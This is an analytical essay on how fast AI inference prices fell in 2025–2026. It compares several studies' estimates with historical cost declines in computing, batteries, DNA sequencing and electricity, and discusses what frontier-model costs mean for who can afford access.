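The starting date probably explains some of the remaining gap. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) puts the median token price at about $30 per million in early 2023 and under $0.50 by early 2026. In Zhu's data, the average posted price rose slightly from January 2025 onward, so most of the fall in token prices seems to have come earlier. Because Zhu's main results use price per token, they don't count any saving from models that need fewer tokens.

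The decline Zhu measured was also uneven. Half of it came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and GPT-5 nano entered the data. From January to July 2026 the index didn't fall.

The size of the fall depends on which benchmarks Zhu includes. Ten older tests link early and recent models on the capability scale, and six showed patterns consistent with developers having trained on the questions. Removing those six barely changed the ranking of models but cut the annual fall from 40% to 29%, and the uncertainty interval then included zero. The estimate changed because the index depends on how far apart the models are on the scale as well as on their order. On the new scale, a given difference in capability went with a smaller difference in price, so the same progress lowered the index less.

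Zhu also tried to estimate the price per completed task, but the estimate was too uncertain to show whether the price had risen or fallen. The token counts came from a single measurement in mid-2026, and the data covered only 14 of the 87 models on the cost frontier in Epoch AI's new study. The data therefore can't confirm or contradict that study.

### Epoch AI's 2026 estimate

In September 2026, Epoch AI again used performance thresholds but measured the cost of answers instead of tokens. In *The plunging price of thought*, Emberson and Roodman (2026) used five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess.

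A reasoning model has a curve of scores at different costs, because users can often choose how much it reasons or limit how many tokens it writes, and more reasoning usually costs more and scores higher. For each date and score, the study looks for the cheapest combination of model, reasoning setting and token limit that reaches the score.

Roodman and Bye summarize the results as quarterly falls. The table adds the log rates.

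| Measure | Fall per quarter | Annual factor | Log rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 47% | 13 | 2.5 |
| Games | 39–43% | 7–10 | 2.0–2.2 |
| Mathematics | 50–52% | 16–19 | 2.8–2.9 |
| Performance level just reached | 66% | 75 | 4.3 |
| Same level two years later | 32% | 4.7 | 1.5 |

The rate of decline differs much more between new and old levels of performance than between subjects. Roodman and Bye describe the later fall as half as fast, comparing 32% with 66%, but in log rates it is only a little over a third as fast. If the log rate declines linearly, a level of performance becomes about 37 times cheaper in its first year and a further 9 times cheaper in its second, or about 350 times cheaper overall. A steady 13-fold fall each year would make it 169 times cheaper over two years.

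This slowdown helps explain why the earlier estimates differ. Epoch AI's 900-fold trend in 2025 started from a level of performance that models had only just reached, and the MIT team found that prices fell fastest at the highest scores. A study that includes many older levels will find a slower average decline, even if it measures every price correctly.

Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, until competition and better technology bring the price down. The method may also contribute. The first model to reach a score may need its most expensive reasoning setting, while a slightly better model can reach the same score at a cheaper setting. The cost then drops steeply even though token prices and profit margins barely change.

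Costs also fall unevenly. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) describes the study's FrontierMath costs as nearly flat between 2025 and 2026, before a sharp drop in mid-2026. The average decline of 47% per quarter is therefore a poor forecast for any particular quarter and task.

### From 30 cents to a twenty-fifth of a cent

The study's best-known example is the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond. Roodman and Bye write that OpenAI's o3, released on January 31, 2025, reached that score for an average of $0.30 per question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest of the three models in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, reached it for $0.0004. They put the fall in cost at 725-fold.

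The first model was almost certainly o3-mini, which OpenAI released on that date. OpenAI didn't release the full o3 until April 2025. Zhu's price data first include o3-mini in February 2025, and Erol and colleagues had already tested it in a study that ended that month. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) and TechSpot both repeat the name o3. The mistake doesn't alter the calculation if the cost and score are o3-mini's, but it implies that the starting point was a larger and more expensive model.

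The fall in this example was also much faster than the study's average. It was 725-fold over 18 months, or about 80-fold a year, which is about six times the overall annual factor and close to the rate for a newly reached level.

It may also depend heavily on one price change. On July 30, 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, as the software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted that day. If the $0.0004 reflects the lower price, the same answers would have cost $0.002 before the cut. The fall would then have been about 145-fold, or 28-fold a year.

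OpenAI credited the cut to more efficient inference, including improvements that its flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made to the code that runs these models. But it cut the price of its middle model, GPT-5.6 Terra, by only 20%. We can't tell from prices alone whether the improvements helped Luna, the smallest model, more, or whether OpenAI accepted a thinner margin on it to win customers.

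## Autumn 2026: the comparison with older technologies, and what it implies for access

Roodman and Bye concluded that AI, at 13-fold a year, is getting cheaper four times faster than DNA sequencing did, six times faster than computing, 18 times faster than lithium batteries and 54 times faster than electricity in the century up to 1973. They wrote that at AI's pace, a $50,000 car would cost $296 two years later.

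These multiples compare log rates. If they were ratios of annual factors, the factor for batteries would be 13 divided by 18, which is less than one, so battery prices would have risen every year. Dividing AI's log rate of 2.565 by each multiple gives the rate that Epoch AI must have used for each older technology, and these rates roughly match the historical data.

| Technology | Multiple | Implied log rate | Implied annual factor | Annual factor from historical data |
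|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 4 | 0.64 | 1.90 | 1.8 |
| Computing | 6 | 0.43 | 1.53 | 1.5 to 1.6 |
| Lithium batteries | 18 | 0.14 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| Electricity | 54 | 0.05 | 1.05 | 1.06 (relative to wages) |

The last column uses NHGRI's genome costs for 2001 and 2022 and Nordhaus's figure for electricity. Its battery and computing figures are totals that TechSpot took from Epoch AI's full study, in which battery costs fell about 100-fold between 1991 and 2024 and computing costs fell by a factor of hundreds of billions over roughly 60 years from 1940.

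### Does the comparison hold?

Epoch AI's detailed data begin only in 2023, though Roodman and Bye say that coarser evidence extends the same rate back to November 2021. At 13-fold a year, AI inference prices match the whole 33-year fall in battery prices in under two years, but they would have to keep falling at that rate for about ten years to match the fall in computing costs. The comparison also favors computing because its data stop in 2001 and so miss the slow years for ordinary processors after 2005. A longer series would probably make AI's lead larger.

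Averages over decades also hide the older technologies' fastest years. Epoch AI's web page for Roodman's full study describes AI's price as falling "faster than electricity, compute, batteries or DNA sequencing ever fell". That is wrong for a single year, because the cost of sequencing a genome fell 21-fold in the year to October 2008. It fell 5.5-fold a year over the four years from October 2007, and compared with that period AI's lead is 1.5 times instead of four. AI has also had faster periods, and on Epoch AI's figures a newly reached level of performance gets about 37 times cheaper in its first year, a larger drop than in sequencing's best year.

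A less obvious problem is that a genome or a kilowatt-hour stays the same product for decades, while Epoch AI's average keeps adding new levels of AI performance, whose prices fall fastest. The price of a two-year-old level falls 4.7-fold a year, which is still 2.4 times as fast as the long-run average for genome sequencing, but well short of four times as fast. In the MIT team's lowest band of scores, prices fell only 1.7-fold a year, slightly slower than for sequencing.

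Developers can also train a model to do well on a test, a problem that doesn't arise with a physical unit such as the kilowatt-hour. Roodman and Bye accept that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy and say their numbers "should not be read as exact". Their results for games such as chess puzzles offer a partial check, since developers probably have less reason to train for those than for science and mathematics tests. Prices for the games fell 7- to 10-fold a year, at least three times the rate for DNA sequencing on a log scale.

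Subsidies from investors raise a similar doubt. In a comment under Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr pointed out that AI companies have been able to sell at a loss while they build the technology, and he expected a much flatter curve if the figures included those losses. A constant subsidy wouldn't affect the rate of decline, but a growing one would make the decline look faster. If providers charged the full cost of an answer in 2023 and only a tenth of it in 2026, the underlying cost would still have fallen about 6-fold a year. To explain AI's whole lead over computing, subsidies and training to the test would together have to account for a roughly 600-fold difference after three years. The MIT team also found that open-weight models got cheaper almost as fast as all models on GPQA Diamond, which counts against a large effect, though the gap was much wider on its mathematics test.

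AI runs on computer chips and gets cheaper whenever they do, so its price decline overlaps with computing's, though only modestly. By Epoch AI's estimate for AI chips, better hardware accounts for about a sixth of the 13-fold fall in log terms. Without that contribution, the price would still fall 8.7-fold a year, about five times computing's rate in log terms.

Long computing series such as Nordhaus's mostly track the price of a fixed amount of calculation, so they leave out the savings from programmers finding ways to do less calculation. The AI series includes those savings. Measured by calculation per dollar, AI chips have been improving at a log rate of 0.40, no faster than computing did from 1940 to 2001. AI prices have therefore fallen faster than computing prices almost entirely because of better models, better software and thinner profit margins.

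The choice of AI estimate matters more than most of these objections. The table uses three estimates to show how many times faster AI's price has fallen than the price of each older technology.

| Compared with | Epoch AI, 13-fold | MIT, 5.3-fold on GPQA Diamond | Zhu, 1.7-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity to 1973 | 54 | 35 | 11 |
| Lithium batteries, 1991–2024 | 18 | 12 | 3.6 |
| Computing, 1940–2001 | 6 | 3.9 | 1.2 |
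| Computing, 1980–2006 | 4.0 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| DNA sequencing, 2001–2022 | 4 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| DNA sequencing, 2007–2011 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

At the MIT rate, AI prices still fall faster than every long-run average and as fast as sequencing costs did in their best four years. At Zhu's rate, they fall more slowly than sequencing costs. Zhu's index covers models of every quality, while Epoch AI tracks the cheapest, and it isn't obvious which approach should be compared with the older series. NHGRI's genome cost, for instance, pools several centers rather than tracking the cheapest.

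Zhu's period also starts only in January 2025. For earlier years, Zhu cites an OECD index of quality-adjusted AI prices, which includes other kinds of model as well as language models. The index fell about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025, or about 2.4-fold a year. On a log scale, that is 1.4 times the rate for sequencing and twice the rate for computing. AI prices therefore fell faster than battery and electricity prices on all of these estimates, but AI's lead over sequencing and computing depends on tracking the price of the cheapest model that can do the job.

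### How long until a $1,000 task costs $1?

For someone who wants to use AI, the practical question is how long an expensive task stays expensive. The time for a price to fall 1,000-fold is

years = ln(1,000) / log rate = 6.91 / log rate

| Annual fall | Price after one year | Price after two years | Years to reach $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | $77 | $5.92 | 2.7 |
| 75-fold at first, slowing to 4.7-fold after two years | $27 | $2.84 | 2.7 |
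| 5-fold | $200 | $40 | 4.3 |
| 1.7-fold (Zhu) | $600 | $361 | 13.5 |

The first two rows reach $1 at the same time, but in the second row most of the saving comes early. From $1, a further 1,000-fold fall would take another 2.7 years in the first row, at 13-fold a year, and about 4.5 years in the second, at 4.7-fold a year.

At Zhu's rate, the 95% interval for the time to reach $1 is about 8 years to more than 60. A buyer who keeps switching to the cheapest adequate model should get there sooner than this market-wide rate implies.

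These times cover only the bill for the AI. If that bill falls from $1,000 to $1 but someone still spends $50 worth of time checking the result, the total falls from $1,050 to $51, and cheaper AI can never take it below $50. A reader named Mira, also commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, called the price of checked and approved work "the price of trust" and expected it to fall much more slowly.

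### The best model keeps getting more expensive to run

A fixed task gets cheaper, but people also want the best model available, and that has become more expensive to run. *The Price of Progress* found that the cost of running whichever model held the record score on each of its three benchmarks rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year.

The MIT team explains how the cost of a record score can rise while inference prices fall. If inference gets 10 times cheaper, but improving the score by 1% takes 100 times as much of it, the new record costs 10 times as much as the old one. The evidence for the exact rate is thin, since the team had only seven record-setting models on GPQA Diamond and five on each of the other benchmarks.

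The team also estimated how much scores improve when spending stays the same. Among models on the cost frontier, GPQA Diamond scores rose by 1.30 a year on the logit scale, and by 0.68 when the regression held cost fixed, so roughly half of the progress accompanied higher spending. The difference was smaller on the AIME papers (2.6 against 2.2) and on SWE-bench Verified (1.1 against 0.89). Holding cost fixed made no difference among the seven GPQA Diamond record-setters alone, so the result depends on which models the regression includes.

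By November 2025, progress on GPQA Diamond had leveled off when the cost of a run was capped. Progress continued on the AIME papers, where a $0.10 model could match what a $1.00 model had achieved about three months earlier. The GPQA Diamond plateau may not have lasted. GPT-5.6 Luna scores 75% at $0.0004 per question, or about eight cents for the whole 198-question test. Eight cents was also the median cost of a run among the models on the MIT team's cost frontier.

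*The Price of Progress* warns that if the cost of the best models keeps rising, access to them may concentrate among users and organizations with large budgets.

### Ord and Denain on who will be able to pay

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord had made the same prediction in a May 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, *Toby Ord on graphs AI companies would prefer you didn't (fully) understand*. Ord said that for a while anyone could use the best AI system for $20 a month, less than the price of a can of Coke a day, "but I think that era is over." He said companies were now improving their models largely by letting them work longer on each question, and customers would have to pay for the extra work. OpenAI had already introduced a subscription at ten times the price.

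Ord's extreme example was a preview version of OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. The model made 1,024 separate attempts at each puzzle and wrote about as much text as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Ord's ten-year-old could solve one in a couple of minutes. *The Price of Progress* puts the model's cost at about $3,000 per puzzle. Ord recalled it as tens of thousands of dollars, and thought a person would cost less than $5.

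Ord was less sure that expensive tiers would be profitable. A tier that costs ten times as much as the one below it earns less than that tier if fewer than a tenth of customers move up, and twice as much if a fifth do. Ord worried more that an AI company or its government might use a million times the usual amount of inference for its own work, outside the market.

In February 2026, Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI published *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, a reply to Ord's later written version of the argument. As Denain summarizes it, Ord holds that reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs. A company can spread the cost of training over all its users, but it pays for long outputs every time someone uses the model.

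Denain agreed with much of this, but not that the cost would persist. Ord had looked at models that were the best available when they came out, not at how the price of the same ability changes afterwards. Denain estimated that this price falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. If it cost $50,000 for the first capable AI to rebuild the web interface of a complex economic model, the same job would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two at the faster rate, or $2,000 after two years at the slower rate.

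They also disagreed about how much more reinforcement learning can deliver. Ord had read from an OpenAI chart that 100 times as much inference raised o1's score on a mathematics test from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much training raised it only from about 33% to 66%. On that reading, training gave about half the gain for each multiplication of computing power, so matching 100 times as much inference would take 100 × 100, or 10,000, times as much training. Denain thought this was too much to conclude from a few points on a chart with no numbers on its horizontal axis, especially since better training methods can make the slope steeper.

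Denain acknowledged weak points in his reply. Models below some size may be unable to do demanding work, however well developers train them. Small models trained on a larger model's output seem more brittle. They also do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so the measured fall in price may partly reflect the choice of test.

Ord and Denain can both be right, because Ord is describing the price of the best model at any date and Denain the price of a fixed level of ability. Suppose a user will pay $1 per task, which today buys the best model. If the best model's price triples each year while the price of any given level of ability falls 13-fold, next year's best model will start at $3 and take five months to fall to $1. The following year's will start at $9 and take ten months. If the best model's price instead rises 18-fold a year and the price of a given level falls 5-fold, the waits are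 nearly two years and about three and a half. In both cases, the user's $1 buys a better model every year, but one that is further behind the best. A delay of a few months is harmless for translating letters but could be serious for defending a computer network against someone with a newer model.

### The case that small budgets catch up

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argued that the gap between rich and poor users of AI will eventually close, because each further increase in computing power buys less. They used a published formula for a language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, as a function of the computing power *C* used to train it:

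loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of computing power can bring the loss below 1.7. Each tenfold increase in *C* removes about 30% of the loss above 1.7.

In their model, better hardware and algorithms give everyone about 3.9 times as much effective computing power each year for the same money, and the leading companies also increase their spending about 3.6-fold a year. With these numbers, the gap in loss between the leaders and a developer with a small budget widens for a little over three years after that budget was last enough to train a leading model, then narrows even though the leaders keep spending more. With an older version of the formula, which has much weaker returns to computing power, the gap peaks after about ten years.

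People who only want to run a model catch up sooner. The calculation uses Epoch AI's slowest estimate from March 2025, a 9-fold annual fall in price, and assumes that a user with a fixed budget per token can run an effectively 9-fold larger model each year. Since a model ten times larger corresponds to one trained with 100 times as much computing power, the user can soon afford to run the largest model available.

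As evidence, they compared the best models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens with the best models at any price. The gap on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, was widest in 2023–2024 and then shrank considerably. Some of the narrowing may come from the test, since scores bunch together as the best models approach the maximum.

A per-token budget is also the wrong constraint for reasoning models. Gundlach and two colleagues were unsure that their argument extends to models that learn by reinforcement or from data they generate, because such models can go beyond imitating human text. The three later co-wrote *The Price of Progress*, which reports rising costs at the frontier. Those costs fit Ord's account better than the earlier argument.

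### What buyers were paying in October 2026

Indexes based on purchases show what customers pay after they have switched models. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) reports two of them. One, from the data company Silicon Data, weights prices by the volume of tokens sold. It fell below $1 per million tokens in October, down 54% from its peak of $2.07 in late May. The other, from the spending-management company Ramp, covers what businesses pay OpenAI and Anthropic, and was down 48% from a peak of $1.22 in late February.

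Neither index holds quality fixed. The fall came partly from OpenAI and Anthropic cutting prices, partly from customers moving to cheaper models, and partly from AI agents. These programs carry out long tasks in many steps, and at each step they reread much of the same text at the discounted rate for cached input. The average price per token can therefore fall while the cost of finishing a task stays the same. Measuring from a peak also exaggerates the trend.

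Silicon Data's head of research attributed part of the October decline to customers switching from frontier models to open ones. This switching bears on Tabarrok's argument that open-weight models threaten the leading developers less than they appear to, because those developers' own models keep getting cheaper at any given level of performance. *The Price of Progress* had found a similar division between open and closed models in November 2025, with open-weight models offering most of the best value at low and middling cost and closed models holding the highest scores.

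AI use has grown substantially as token prices have fallen. In Ramp's data, businesses used more tokens in August and September while their spending stayed flat, so the extra use roughly offset the lower price. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that near-daily use of AI had more than doubled. Stewart also cited an upper-bound estimate from Epoch AI that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist, which assumes they run on cheap models.

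A low price can take a long time to change how people work, as it did with electricity. Power stations began selling current in the early 1880s, but American factories saw the large productivity gains only in the 1920s. Many owners at first replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. They saved more once they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work, but they often had to wait until an old factory was due for replacement.
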